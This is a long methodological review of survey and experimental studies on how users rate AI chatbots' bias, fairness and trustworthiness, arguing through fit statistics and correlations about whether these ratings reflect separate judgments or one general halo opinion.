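Even with the additions, the fit was mixed. One common measure of misfit is the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA:

RMSEA = √((chi-square − degrees of freedom) / (degrees of freedom × (people − 1)))

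The plain model's RMSEA in the exploratory half is √((91.71 − 20) / (20 × 375)), or 0.098. The adjusted model's RMSEA in the confirmatory half was 0.09, still above the conventional limit of 0.08. Other measures of fit were more favourable. The adjusted model's predicted correlations typically differed from the observed ones by only about 0.03.

Yankouskaya and colleagues reply that RMSEA tends to be too high in models with few degrees of freedom. They simulated 2,000 datasets in which the adjusted model was true and concluded that chance could explain a value of 0.09. But about 95% of the simulated values were between 0.05 and 0.08, so 0.09 would be unusual. The simulated median of 0.06 is also surprisingly high, because when a model is correct, chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom and about half of the RMSEAs should be at or near zero.

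The published correlations suggest where the plain single-factor model fits poorly. For the whole sample, it predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between clear explanations and use of feedback, but the observed figure is 0.60. It also underestimates the correlations of data security with accuracy (0.57 predicted, 0.66 observed) and with fairness (0.56 predicted, 0.64 observed). The three correlations among accuracy, data security and fairness are the highest in the table. The preprint instead names accuracy, safety and clear explanations as the most closely associated, although their correlations with one another (0.48 to 0.53) are all below average.

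Fairness may therefore belong to a small group with accuracy and data security. Answers to these three statements correlate at 0.66 on average, answers to the other five at 0.56, and answers across the two groups at 0.52, which gives an HTMT of about 0.87. The groups would count as separate under the 0.90 cut-off but not under the stricter 0.85 one. Even this slight separation is probably exaggerated, because it comes from grouping the answers after looking at their correlations. The three statements also come first in the published questionnaire, so people may have answered them similarly because they were next to each other.

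Yankouskaya and colleagues also fitted two- and three-factor models in the exploratory half, but the preprint reports fit statistics only for the one-factor model. Readers therefore can't tell how much better the larger models fitted.

### One model per person

Each participant rated only their main model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, so the correlations reflect differences between models as well as differences between people. If users of one model scored it higher on everything because it really was better, that would strengthen the general factor even if every user judged each quality separately.

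All the participants also used their main model almost daily or relied on it significantly. People who found a model unfair may have stopped using it, or never chosen it as their main one. Their absence could raise or lower the correlations. If each person had rated several models, the researchers could have checked whether the models a person found more accurate were also the ones they found fairer.

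### The case for a single score

Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend adding the eight answers into a total from 0 to 80. They argue that a sum is more reliable than any single answer because random errors partly cancel out, and that researchers commonly report other short trust questionnaires as totals. The total is a sensible measure of how favourably a frequent user views a model overall. People who found their model more helpful in their personal life also had higher totals, as one would expect from a measure of general approval.

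But adding up the scores dilutes separate opinions as well as random error. Even for the users in the earlier example who distinguished all eight qualities, separate opinions of fairness would make up less than 1% of the variation in the total. If a change to a model cut its average fairness score from 6.8 to 3.8 and nothing else changed, the average total would fall only from about 57 to 54.

Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that a total score could conceal a rise in perceived accuracy and a fall in perceived privacy. They suggest also looking at individual answers, but with caution because the answers have so much in common. *Perceived Trustworthiness as a Pathway Linking ADHD Traits to Large Language Models* (Yankouskaya, Kuhail and colleagues, 2026) treats perceived trustworthiness as one variable in a study of dependence on language models in Britain and China. A single score suits a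 question about general trustworthiness, but it can't show whether perceived fairness had any effect of its own.

The average answer to the fairness statement is more useful than the total for developers who want to know how fair users find a model. One person's answer may contain a lot of random error, but most of it cancels out across 752 people, so the average of 6.78 has a margin of error of only about 0.17. A three-point drop is also much easier to notice on a scale from 0 to 10 than in a total out of 80. However, the average still combines bias with fairness, and general approval may influence it.

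## Questionnaires that report separate factors

The PT-LLM-8 had only one question on fairness, so it could not have separated perceived fairness from general approval. Questionnaires with several questions on each quality can test whether the qualities are distinct, and their developers usually report that they are. The strength of this evidence depends on which questions the developers kept and how they analyzed the answers.

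### Perceived bias in chatbots for emotional support

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Spain, Italy, France, Germany and the Netherlands. They analysed the answers of 1,343 people who had used a chatbot for emotional support, for example to manage stress. The final questionnaire has 36 statements on seven constructs: trust, privacy, personalization, perceived bias, perceived benefits, actual use and "humanlikeness". They wrote the bias statements themselves. They say that existing scales of algorithmic fairness and AI bias did not cover a chatbot's assumptions about a user's culture, gender or sexual orientation.

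The HTMT for perceived bias and trust is 0.72, well below the stricter cut-off of 0.85. All 21 pairs of constructs are below that cut-off. The highest value is 0.82, for trust and privacy, and the value for perceived bias and perceived benefits is 0.80.

But 0.72 is also typical of this questionnaire, whose 21 ratios between constructs run from 0.61 to 0.82 and average 0.73. Perceived bias has the same ratio with humanlikeness as with trust, although a chatbot can feel like a person without being impartial. A general opinion of the chatbot would produce this kind of pattern. If every pair of constructs correlated at 0.73, a general factor would account for 73% of the common variance (the ECV), and omega hierarchical would be about 0.91. By the usual rules of thumb, the questionnaire would then be "essentially unidimensional", even though every pair of constructs counts as distinct. The bias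 scale does seem to measure something of its own, but on the same assumption this explains only 23% of the variation in the bias score. The general opinion explains about 61%, and random error explains the rest.

The results are less favourable on another common test, the Fornell-Larcker rule, which requires the square root of a factor's AVE to exceed its correlation with each other factor. Amat-Lefort and colleagues did not report this test, but their figures allow an approximate version that uses HTMT in place of the correlations. Trust has an AVE of 0.605, and the square root, 0.78, is below its HTMT of 0.82 with privacy, so that pair fails. Perceived bias has an AVE of 0.515 and a square root of 0.72, which is below its HTMT with benefits (0.80) and level with its HTMT with trust. These failures are weak evidence that the constructs are the same, because scales with noisy questions are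 more likely to fail, and the bias scale has the second-lowest AVE of the seven. Some of the overlap between trust and privacy also comes from the wording, since one of the four privacy statements is "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely".

### What the bias statements ask

All five statements in the final bias scale describe good behavior by a chatbot. In three, the chatbot avoids biased assumptions about the user's religion or culture, gender, or sexual orientation. In the other two, it respects the user's viewpoints and understands their cultural context. Those two could equally belong to a scale of empathy or personalization, and in the exploratory analysis both had secondary loadings above 0.3 on humanlikeness.

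The researchers had also written a general statement, "Overall, the chatbot's responses seem impartial and unbiased". Its loading on the bias factor was 0.64, higher than those of the statements about viewpoints and cultural context (0.57 and 0.56). They later removed it to improve discriminant validity and kept the other two. This may be a sensible way to build a scale with little overlap between factors, but it means the small overlap is partly the result of selection and is weaker evidence of how people judge bias. They also removed a statement about not pushing a single view of well-being because its loading was low, so the scale hardly measures whether the chatbot favours some viewpoints over others.

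Because the statements are favourable, agreement with them means *low* perceived bias. Amat-Lefort and colleagues report that perceived bias reduces trust and benefits, but they don't mention reversing the scores. If they had left the scores as they were, the negative results would mean that users who saw less bias also saw fewer benefits. Their other figures make this very unlikely. In their model, the correlation between low bias and benefits is the direct path plus the links through humanlikeness, personalization and privacy:

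0.297 + (0.263 × 0.72) + (0.312 × 0.73) + (0.138 × 0.70) = 0.81

Each product is an attribute's path to benefits times its correlation with low bias. The total is close to the published ratio of 0.80, but it would have been 0.22 if the direct path were negative. The researchers must therefore have reversed the scores before fitting this model, so they interpreted the sign correctly.

### An analysis that favoured separate factors

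Amat-Lefort and colleagues ran one exploratory analysis on the statements about bias, privacy, personalization, empathy and human likeness, and another on the statements about trust, benefits and use. Because bias and trust were in different analyses, neither could have shown that users' answers about them belonged together. The confirmatory analysis included all the statements, but it assigned each one to a single factor in advance.

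The researchers had planned separate scales for cognitive empathy (understanding the user's feelings), affective empathy (sharing them) and anthropomorphism (seeming human). But nearly all the statements in these scales loaded most strongly on one factor, which the researchers named humanlikeness. They concluded that users form one overall impression of whether a chatbot feels human. Exploratory factor analysis can therefore show that people do not make a distinction that researchers make, and it would have been the natural way to test whether people distinguish bias from trust.

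Two other choices probably made the factors look more separate than they are. The researchers removed statements that loaded strongly on more than one factor, the ones that would have shown overlap. They also excluded people who gave the same answer throughout, which is a standard way to catch careless respondents. But all the bias and trust statements are favourable, so a user who thought the chatbot was good in every way might have answered like that too.

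The confirmatory test also seems less independent than Amat-Lefort and colleagues report. They say they explored the data in one random half of the sample and tested the structure in the other half, 672 people. With a sample that size, their chi-square of 2,359 with 573 degrees of freedom would give an RMSEA of 0.068. They report 0.048, which fits a sample of about 1,350. The test therefore appears to have used the whole sample, including the people whose answers had shaped the questionnaire.

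The model's path from perceived bias to trust is only −0.111, compared with 0.486 for the path from privacy. The bias path describes how trust differs between people who see different amounts of bias but rate the chatbot the same on privacy, personalization and humanlikeness. Most of the relationship between perceived bias and trust thus disappears once those ratings are held constant. Perceived bias may matter little for trust in this setting, or it may matter mainly through a general opinion of the chatbot that all these ratings reflect. We can't determine which from a single survey.

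### Fairness and trustworthiness in a loan decision

The seven constructs do not include perceived fairness. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) measured it alongside trustworthiness in a pilot study with 58 people. The participants read about an automated system that had refused someone a home loan. They all learned which facts the system had considered. Some also learned how important each fact was, and some of these learned what would have changed the decision as well.

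Ratings of procedural fairness and trustworthiness correlated at 0.78. Schoeffer and colleagues report only that every scale had a reliability above 0.8. If both reliabilities were 0.90, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.87, and if both were barely above 0.80, it would be close to 0.975. With any value in that range, most researchers would at least want to investigate further before treating the two scores as separate. The sample is very small, though, and even before the correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.86.

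The other correlations don't fit a single general opinion. Informational fairness, the quality of the system's explanations, correlated at 0.72 with trustworthiness but at only 0.47 with procedural fairness, which itself correlated at 0.78 with trustworthiness. If one opinion produced all three scores, it would have to explain 0.78 × 0.72 / 0.47, or 119%, of the variation in trustworthiness. That is impossible, though chance could account for the excess in a sample this small. More likely, participants judged the procedure and the explanations somewhat separately, then used both to decide whether the system was trustworthy. The two fairness scores together predict about 77% of the variation in trustworthiness, and random error could account for most of the rest.

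This is hardly surprising, because participants had only a short description of one decision, with no record of the system's past performance and no information about who had built it. The wording of the questionnaire also encouraged them to rely on fairness, since three of the six trustworthiness statements were about judgments based on the explanations or on the participant's understanding of the procedures. People with other evidence about the system might have relied less on fairness.

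The study can't separate bias from fairness, because two of its five statements on procedural fairness are about bias. One says that the procedures are "free of bias", and the other says that decisions are based on facts, not personal biases.

### Where "unbiased" falls among chatbot users

*Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) asked 123 Americans about trust, fairness and risk in chatbots. The ten fairness statements formed two factors. The first contains eight statements, including that a chatbot's outcomes are accurate, "neutral and unbiased", "just" and "fair". The second contains two statements about politeness. The separate politeness factor supports the earlier suspicion that a chatbot can get a high "fairness" score for being polite, even if nobody judges its decisions to be just.

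Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that users make fine distinctions within trust, fairness and risk. One of their reasons is that the average scores differ, with politeness at 3.88 out of 5 and the larger fairness factor at 3.40. The correlations are more informative, because averages can differ even when everyone's ratings rise and fall together. Each row below shows the correlation between the eight-statement fairness score and another score, before and after correcting for random error.

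| Paired with the fairness score | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that the chatbot will act in the user's interest | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Trust that the chatbot is reliable | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Politeness | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Trust that using the chatbot carries little personal risk | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Likelihood of discriminatory output | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Likelihood of unhelpful or false output | −0.67 | −0.77 |

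Perceived fairness correlates more strongly with trust in the chatbot's good intentions than with politeness, which the fairness scale groups it with. That correlation is even slightly stronger than the one between the two leading kinds of trust (0.81 after correction). The researchers factored the trust, fairness and risk questions separately, so the boundaries between those three groups came from the study's design. A joint analysis might well have put "fair" and "acts in my best interest" on the same factor.

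The discriminatory output score measures how likely people think a chatbot is to reproduce stereotypes, use exclusionary language or insult a group, which comes close to perceived bias as a judgment about groups. Its correlation with the fairness score is −0.64, weaker than that of either of the two leading kinds of trust, even though the fairness score includes the statement about being "neutral and unbiased". In this survey, "unbiased" seems to be general praise, like "fair" and "just", while predicting what a chatbot will say about certain groups is a more distinct judgment.

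The emotional-support survey fits this reading. Most of its final bias statements were about particular assumptions, and its developers removed the general one, about being "impartial and unbiased", to reduce overlap. In the loan study, where the fairness statements were broad, the link with trustworthiness was much stronger. This pattern matches Cooper's expectation that concrete questions show less halo, but it is only tentative because the studies used different surveys, systems and comparison scales. The discrimination questions also differ from the fairness statements in that they describe something bad.

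### Two constructs or two kinds of wording?

Trust research shows how much wording can matter. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Seven items are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and treated them as opposite ends of one dimension.

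In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested whether trust and distrust are separate factors. They showed 1,485 Americans two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed (the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000). A one-factor model fitted the 2,970 sets of answers badly, with an RMSEA of 0.157. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, but its RMSEA of 0.103 was still well above the preset limit of 0.06. The researchers advise against ever combining the items into one score.

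Besides model fit, the preprint of *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust, or about −0.77 after correcting for random error. Trust and distrust also related differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. The researchers argue that if distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two correlations for each kind of feeling would differ only in sign.

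A habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same asymmetry. Suppose trust and distrust are exact opposites, so that positive feelings correlate at 0.29 with one and −0.29 with the other. If some people give higher numbers on every question, each correlation rises slightly. Adding 0.12 gives exactly 0.41 and −0.17. For negative feelings, adding 0.07 to −0.39 and 0.39 gives −0.32 and 0.46. A modest response habit is therefore enough to explain the pattern, though it may not be the true explanation.

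The size of the correlation between trust and distrust also depends on whether one compares systems or people. Across the averages for the four videos, the correlation is stronger than −0.99. Among people who watched the *same* video, the published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.46. Viewers agreed that a failing system deserved less trust and more distrust. The reason for the weaker correlation among viewers of the same video is less clear. Some may have been both impressed and wary, or some may have used the response scale differently from others.

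Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of favourable and unfavourable wording could have created the two factors, but they answer that theory independently supports the distinction. Someone new to chatbots may neither trust nor distrust them, and a low trust score alone can't distinguish that person from one who has learned to be suspicious. Someone else may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references. The first example is a good argument for asking about distrust separately. The second is less convincing, because that person's opinion could still lie on a single dimension for each task. Even if people can hold both attitudes, that doesn't show that these 12 items measure them.

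McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two factors in the same questionnaire but gave the opposite advice. They explored the structure with 270 Americans and confirmed it with another 270. They could not rule out that the factors came from the reverse-scored items, or that both reflected a broader trust factor. They judged the total score fit for use because the 12 items had a reliability of 0.94, although a questionnaire with two factors can easily reach that figure. Their three-item short version avoids the problem by keeping only favourable items, on confidence, reliability and trust, but without distrust items it can't help settle the dispute.

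Trust and distrust may be separate constructs, but this evidence doesn't prove it. Factor analysis of the existing items can't settle the question, because all the trust items are worded favourably and all the distrust items unfavourably, so separate factors could reflect either content or wording.

### What this means for scales of bias

A bias scale can easily have the same flaw, since its statements tend to describe faults while those about fairness or trust describe merits. The trust questionnaire gives a rough idea of how much wording might matter. Trust and distrust may be one thing, yet their correlation is 0.77 in size after correction, low enough to count as separate under both common HTMT cut-offs. A correlation of −0.77 between a negatively worded bias scale and fairness would therefore be poor evidence that people judge the two separately. The −0.64 between fairness and discriminatory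 output in the survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues is weaker, but not by enough to dismiss the effect of wording.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues avoided this flaw by making every bias statement favourable, so unfavourable wording can't have separated bias from trust in their data. But a habit of agreeing would push all their correlations up, so the true relationship between perceived bias and trust could be weaker than 0.72. Favourable wording may also change what the statements measure. Someone who has never told a chatbot their religion can agree that it "avoids making biased assumptions" about their religion, although it has had no chance to make any.

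The remedy is to vary content and wording independently, treating wording as a method in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Four groups of statements would be enough, for example:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | It treats all groups alike | It favours some groups over others |
| Trust | I would rely on its answers | I would be uneasy relying on its answers |

After reversing the unfavourable scores, a researcher can check whether answers depend on a statement's topic, its wording or both. If people judge bias and trust separately, the two bias statements should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a trust statement. If wording is driving the results, the two unfavourable statements should correlate even though one is about bias and the other about trust. When both effects are present, a model with factors for topic and wording could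 estimate the size of each. The model would need several statements for each combination of topic and wording, because with only one, a careless reading of a word such as "uneasy" could be mistaken for an opinion.

### Differences between groups of respondents

A correlation for a whole sample can hide differences in how groups of people connect the qualities. In the emotional-support survey, the path from perceived bias to trust was statistically significant only among users in Italy and Spain (−0.332), not in Britain and the United States (−0.037) or in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.034). These regional paths appear to be unstandardized, so the comparable overall figure is −0.123, not −0.111. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that this is because southern European cultures are less comfortable with uncertainty and more sensitive to signs of prejudice.

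The researchers had described these cultural differences before presenting their results, but they treated the comparison of groups as exploratory and didn't predict the direction of any differences. They also made about 130 comparisons between pairs of groups, covering ten paths and five ways of dividing the sample, and six or seven of these would reach significance by chance. They found differences in 26 combinations of path and grouping, so chance can't explain them all, but it could explain any particular one. The national samples also differ in ways that have little to do with culture. About 59% of British respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 20% of French respondents. A quarter of the British users said they had a PhD, compared with 1% of the French users. Regional differences like this need to be replicated in samples that are more alike.

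Tolsdorf and colleagues used a method that groups people by their pattern of scores, and found three groups. The 37 "Hesitant Skeptics" had low trust and low fairness scores and saw the most risk, as we would expect if people had a single overall opinion. The 42 "Cautious Trusters" and the 44 "Confident Adopters" had the same average fairness score, 3.71, and nearly the same trust scores, but the cautious group thought discriminatory output more likely (2.06 against 1.43 on a five-point scale). This difference looks like a separate judgment about bias, but all 44 Confident Adopters also gave the lowest possible answer to all four questions about offensive language, so the group may consist partly of people who choose the lowest answer whenever they are asked about anything bad.

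Answers also varied with participants' experience and identity. Three quarters of the Confident Adopters used chatbots more than once a week, compared with 41% of the Hesitant Skeptics. Non-heterosexual participants made up 35% of the sceptical group and about 16% of each of the others. In the loan study, people who knew more about AI rated the system higher on both kinds of fairness and on trustworthiness. Differences like these can strengthen a general factor even without a halo effect. If frequent users have seen good answers and infrequent users have mostly read about bad ones, combining the two groups will make all the ratings correlate.

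For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about stories ChatGPT had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" in situations such as buying a car. The nine non-binary and transgender participants were often frustrated by the stories about non-binary characters, which they found condescending and too focused on struggles with identity. Women objected to emotional and hesitant female characters. Men noticed some stereotypes but had fewer concerns. Yet the three groups had similar opinions of ChatGPT's accuracy. If participants' judgements of bias and accuracy came from a single overall opinion, the groups that saw more bias should also have found the model less accurate.

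The participants meant different things by bias. Besides stereotypes, they mentioned a preference for older or widely accepted information and a tendency to correct slang. One said that what is "unfair to me may be fair to you". Their answers to a questionnaire item on whether ChatGPT was biased would therefore have combined judgments about several different things.

Gaba and colleagues also measured trust in ChatGPT's performance separately from moral trust. Men reported higher trust, especially in performance. Non-binary participants also reported higher trust in its performance, but similar moral trust. Each group had only eight or nine people, so the scores are weak evidence. The combination makes sense, though, because someone can find a chatbot's stories about people like them insulting and still rely on it to tidy up an email. If so, the relationship between perceived bias and trust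 will depend on which kind of trust a questionnaire measures. The short scale by McGrath and colleagues covers confidence, reliability and trust but not integrity, so it might show a weaker link with perceived bias than a scale of moral trust would.

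## What happens to the other ratings when one property is changed

An experiment can show how removing a chatbot's bias would affect people's trust in it, whereas a survey can show only that people who see less bias also trust it more. Researchers change one property of a system, randomly assign people to the old or new version, and compare the ratings. Random assignment spreads generous raters and AI enthusiasts roughly evenly between the versions, so differences between people are unlikely to explain a large gap in ratings.

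If two ratings reflect a single opinion, every change must affect them in the same ratio. Suppose fairness ratings load 0.8 on that opinion and trust ratings load 0.6. A change that improves the opinion by half a standard deviation will raise fairness ratings by 0.4 standard deviations and trust ratings by 0.3. A smaller improvement will raise both by less, but still in a ratio of four to three. If two changes produce clearly different ratios, people are making at least two judgments, however strongly the ratings correlate in a survey.

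When a change affects both ratings, the reason is harder to identify. There could be a halo effect, the questions could overlap, or raters could have reasonably inferred one quality from the other, as the earlier table of predictions showed.

### One job interview with four faces

Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep Bias*, measured trust, fairness and perceived bias separately in an experiment on AI job interviews. They analysed data from 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States who did a simulated interview for a customer support job. The interviewer was a lifelike video avatar that used a language model to ask four questions and respond to the answers. It looked like a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. The participants were also Black or white men and women, so the avatar matched them in both race and gender, in only one, or in neither. The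 avatar then gave every participant the same polite, prewritten rejection.

Participants rated their trust after the interview but before the rejection, using 27 pairs of opposites such as "Unreliable" and "Reliable". They answered the questions on fairness and bias after the rejection.

| Rating | When participants gave it | Effect of a racial mismatch | Effect of matching in only race or only gender |
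|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | Before the rejection | None detected | None detected |
| Perceived ethnic bias (1 to 5) | After the rejection | Rose from 1.82 to 2.19 | None detected |
| Distributive fairness (1 to 5) | After the rejection | None detected | About 0.28 lower than with a match in both or neither |
| Procedural fairness (1 to 5) | After the rejection | Not reported | Not reported |

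Different changes affected the ratings for perceived ethnic bias and distributive fairness. A racial mismatch raised perceived ethnic bias by about 0.31 standard deviations, but the average distributive fairness rating was 2.77 with or without a racial match. A match in only race or only gender lowered distributive fairness by about 0.29 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on perceived ethnic bias. These results suggest that participants judged bias and the fairness of the outcome separately rather than forming a single opinion.

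The evidence is fragile, though. With this many participants, each effect has a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations, so a racial mismatch could have affected fairness almost as much as it seems to have affected perceived bias. The two significant results, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.030, came from 15 tests on trust, bias and fairness. The researchers also started from a theory that predicted people would favour avatars like themselves, but not that a partial match would seem less fair than no match.

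The results for trust are even harder to interpret because participants rated it earlier, when the avatar had only asked them friendly questions. They rated bias and fairness after it had rejected them. Trust might also have varied with the match if participants had rated it after the rejection, and perceived bias might not have varied if they had rated it before. The experiment therefore can't show that trust is separate from the other two.

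The trust scale was sensitive enough to pick up some differences between avatars. Participants rated the Black avatars 5.64 on average for cognitive trust, which covers qualities such as competence and reliability, and the white avatars 5.28. There was only one face for each combination of race and sex, so this difference could reflect the particular faces. One of the word pairs on the trust scale was "Unfair" and "Fair", so participants also rated fairness before the rejection. Analysing that item alone would show whether perceived fairness varied with the match at that point.

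The choice of questions also matters, because answers about ethnicity are the most likely to change with the avatar's race. The bias questionnaire had four statements, including one about gender and one about being evaluated "fairly, regardless of my identity", but the published result covers only ethnicity. The procedural fairness scale would have allowed a stricter test because it covers consistency and respect as well as bias, but Lau and colleagues do not report how matching affected it.

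### Learning that a loan model is biased

The avatar's appearance gave participants a reason to suspect bias, but no evidence of it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) used a biased model, which they had deliberately trained on data skewed against women. They asked 350 Americans to predict, with the model's help, whether loan applicants would repay on time. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

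Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. Goyal and colleagues call these direct and indirect bias. Some people in each group also saw charts of how much each fact contributed to a prediction. After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men. They also told some of the second group which colleges had mostly female students.

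After each round, participants rated several statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average ratings changed. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Statement about the system | Direct bias: adding charts | Indirect bias: adding charts | Indirect bias with charts: revealing the bias and the link to women's colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair across genders | −0.89* | +0.11 | −0.66* |
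| It works well | −0.38* | +0.03 | −0.33* |
| I am confident in it | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.33* |
| I feel safe relying on it | +0.03 | +0.24 | −0.25* |
| Its outputs are predictable | +0.14 | +0.69* | −0.12 |

These figures show that fairness and predictability ratings can change separately. The charts made the model seem much more predictable when the bias was indirect, and much less fair when the bias was direct. In each case, the other rating hardly changed.

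The case for separating fairness from trust is less clear. Each time participants learned about the bias, the fairness rating fell about twice as much as the rating of how well the system worked (2.3 times as much in one case and 2.0 in the other). A roughly constant ratio is what we would expect if both ratings reflected a single opinion of the model. But this explanation requires the rating of fairness between genders to be a much better indicator of people's general view of a model than the rating of how well it works. More likely, participants made a specific judgment about gender bias, which then lowered their trust by a smaller amount. That drop in trust may be a reasonable inference rather than a halo effect, because someone who learns that a model marks people down for attending a women's college has good reason to doubt its predictions.

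When the bias was direct, participants who saw the charts rated the model as less fair than those who saw no charts, but the share of women they predicted would repay was 13 percentage points lower. They apparently relied more on the model's predictions about women.

Before the task, Goyal and colleagues also measured how much participants trusted AI in general. They report that more trusting people gave the model higher fairness ratings only when the bias was indirect. The weak form of halo, in which people fill gaps in their knowledge from a general impression, predicts this pattern. Someone who can see that the model counts gender against women has little need to guess whether it is fair. If the bias works through the names of colleges, most people won't notice it, so they judge the model's fairness by their general attitude to AI.

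But the figures barely support the contrast between direct and indirect bias. In three analyses, the estimated effects of general trust on fairness ratings were nearly the same for direct bias (1.31, 1.70 and 0.89) as for indirect bias (1.54, 1.69 and 1.13). Only the effects for indirect bias were statistically significant, mainly because 231 people saw the indirect version and only 119 saw the direct one. Goyal and colleagues do not report a test of the difference, and the published margins of error are far too wide to show that the effects differ. General trust may have influenced fairness ratings about equally in both cases. The researchers also didn't change anyone's general trust, so a habit of choosing high numbers could explain some of the relationship between trust and fairness ratings.

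The experiment measured at most two of the three notions. A statement that a system is "fair across different genders" is as much about bias as about fairness, so the ratings can't show whether participants distinguished between the two.

### When better performance looks like less bias

Other experiments changed how well a system or decision performed and asked people about bias. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people rated an AI fact-checker as less biased when they had read that it was more accurate. The effect was small (r = 0.11) but clear in a sample of more than 1,000. Inferring less bias from higher accuracy could be reasonable, because if 97% of a fact-checker's verdicts are correct, bias can have distorted at most 3% of them.

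Another comparison in the same experiment looks more like a halo effect. Some people read only that the system was 97% accurate, while others also read that this was industry-leading. The second group perceived less bias (r = 0.13). The praise may have improved their general opinion of the system, or it may have made the 97% easier to believe.

*Artificial fairness?* compared ratings of algorithmic and human decisions in policing. Participants rated decisions as less biased and more trustworthy when they turned out well, whether or not an algorithm was involved. But a good outcome is poor evidence that a decision was unbiased, since a biased decision can turn out well by luck. The test statistic for bias implies an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. The printed averages, 1.07 and −1.07, would make the effect ten times as large, so they probably contain a misplaced decimal point.

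Even here, ratings of bias and trustworthiness did not always change together. Participants found the decisions more trustworthy in one scenario than in the other, but their average ratings of bias were almost the same in both. The outcome affected both ratings, while the scenario mainly affected trustworthiness, which is hard to explain if both ratings reflect a single opinion of the decisions.

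### The same model or text, described differently

Ratings can also change when people are told something different about the same system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 Americans one of six language models from the GPT and Claude families. Before using it, participants saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw the page for a stronger model, and a third saw the page for a weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

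Before the tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. Their average combined scores for usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. The gaps narrowed after participants used the models but didn't close.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work (p = 0.276), while more capable models produced better work (p = 0.0006). A modest effect of the descriptions is still possible, because the estimate was 0.14 standard deviations for each step up in the description, with a margin of error of about 0.25. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, but the human raters agreed with each other no better.

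The quality of people's work also had little relation to how their opinions changed. It correlated at −0.01 with the change in their ratings of usefulness and ease of use, and at 0.11 with the change in their ratings of intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations correlated much more strongly with these changes, at 0.47 and 0.50 respectively.

A chatbot's reputation could therefore contribute to a general factor in surveys, even among people who all use the same model. Morabito and colleagues could test this further with their existing data by separating ratings of ease of use from ratings of usefulness, which the published results combine. The page gave no information about ease of use, so if a better description also raised ease-of-use ratings, a halo effect could well be the cause.

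*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the label on a text. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers to health questions, each marked as human-authored or AI-generated. The researchers swapped the labels between participants, so the same answer appeared with both. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.80 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. The paper gives the effect size as 0.39 in the text and 0.23 in a table. The averages and their spread imply about 0.21, so the smaller figure is more plausible.

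The actual author affected ratings more than the label did, and in the opposite direction. Participants rated answers written by GPT-4o 3.85 on average and those written by health professionals 3.62, regardless of the label. They seem to have valued something in the AI's answers while marking down answers they believed an AI had written. An author's identity is relevant to whether a reader should trust medical advice, so the label's effect isn't necessarily a halo effect. Language models acting as judges also favored answers with the human label.

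Morabito and colleagues measured none of the three notions, and Sun and colleagues measured only trust. Their experiments show that a description can change ratings even when the product stays the same, but not whether it would change ratings of bias, fairness and trustworthiness by the same amount.

### Confident wording and hidden errors

An older experiment found similar problems when people looked for specific faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write in a cautious, ordinary or assertive style, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. They compared the results with their own careful checks of a smaller set of answers. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 5 percentage points in cautious answers, 16 in ordinary answers and 22 in assertive ones. They also underestimated how repetitive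 the assertive answers were.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing halo directly. Crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer that the model had written for a different request. They rightly marked these answers as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. Neither fault depends on the request, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of it.

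Ratings of repetition, formatting and refusal to answer stayed about the same despite the mismatch. Seeing whether a model has refused to answer takes less work than checking facts, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other more about refusals than about facts. This fits Cooper's expectation that concrete questions show less of a halo effect.

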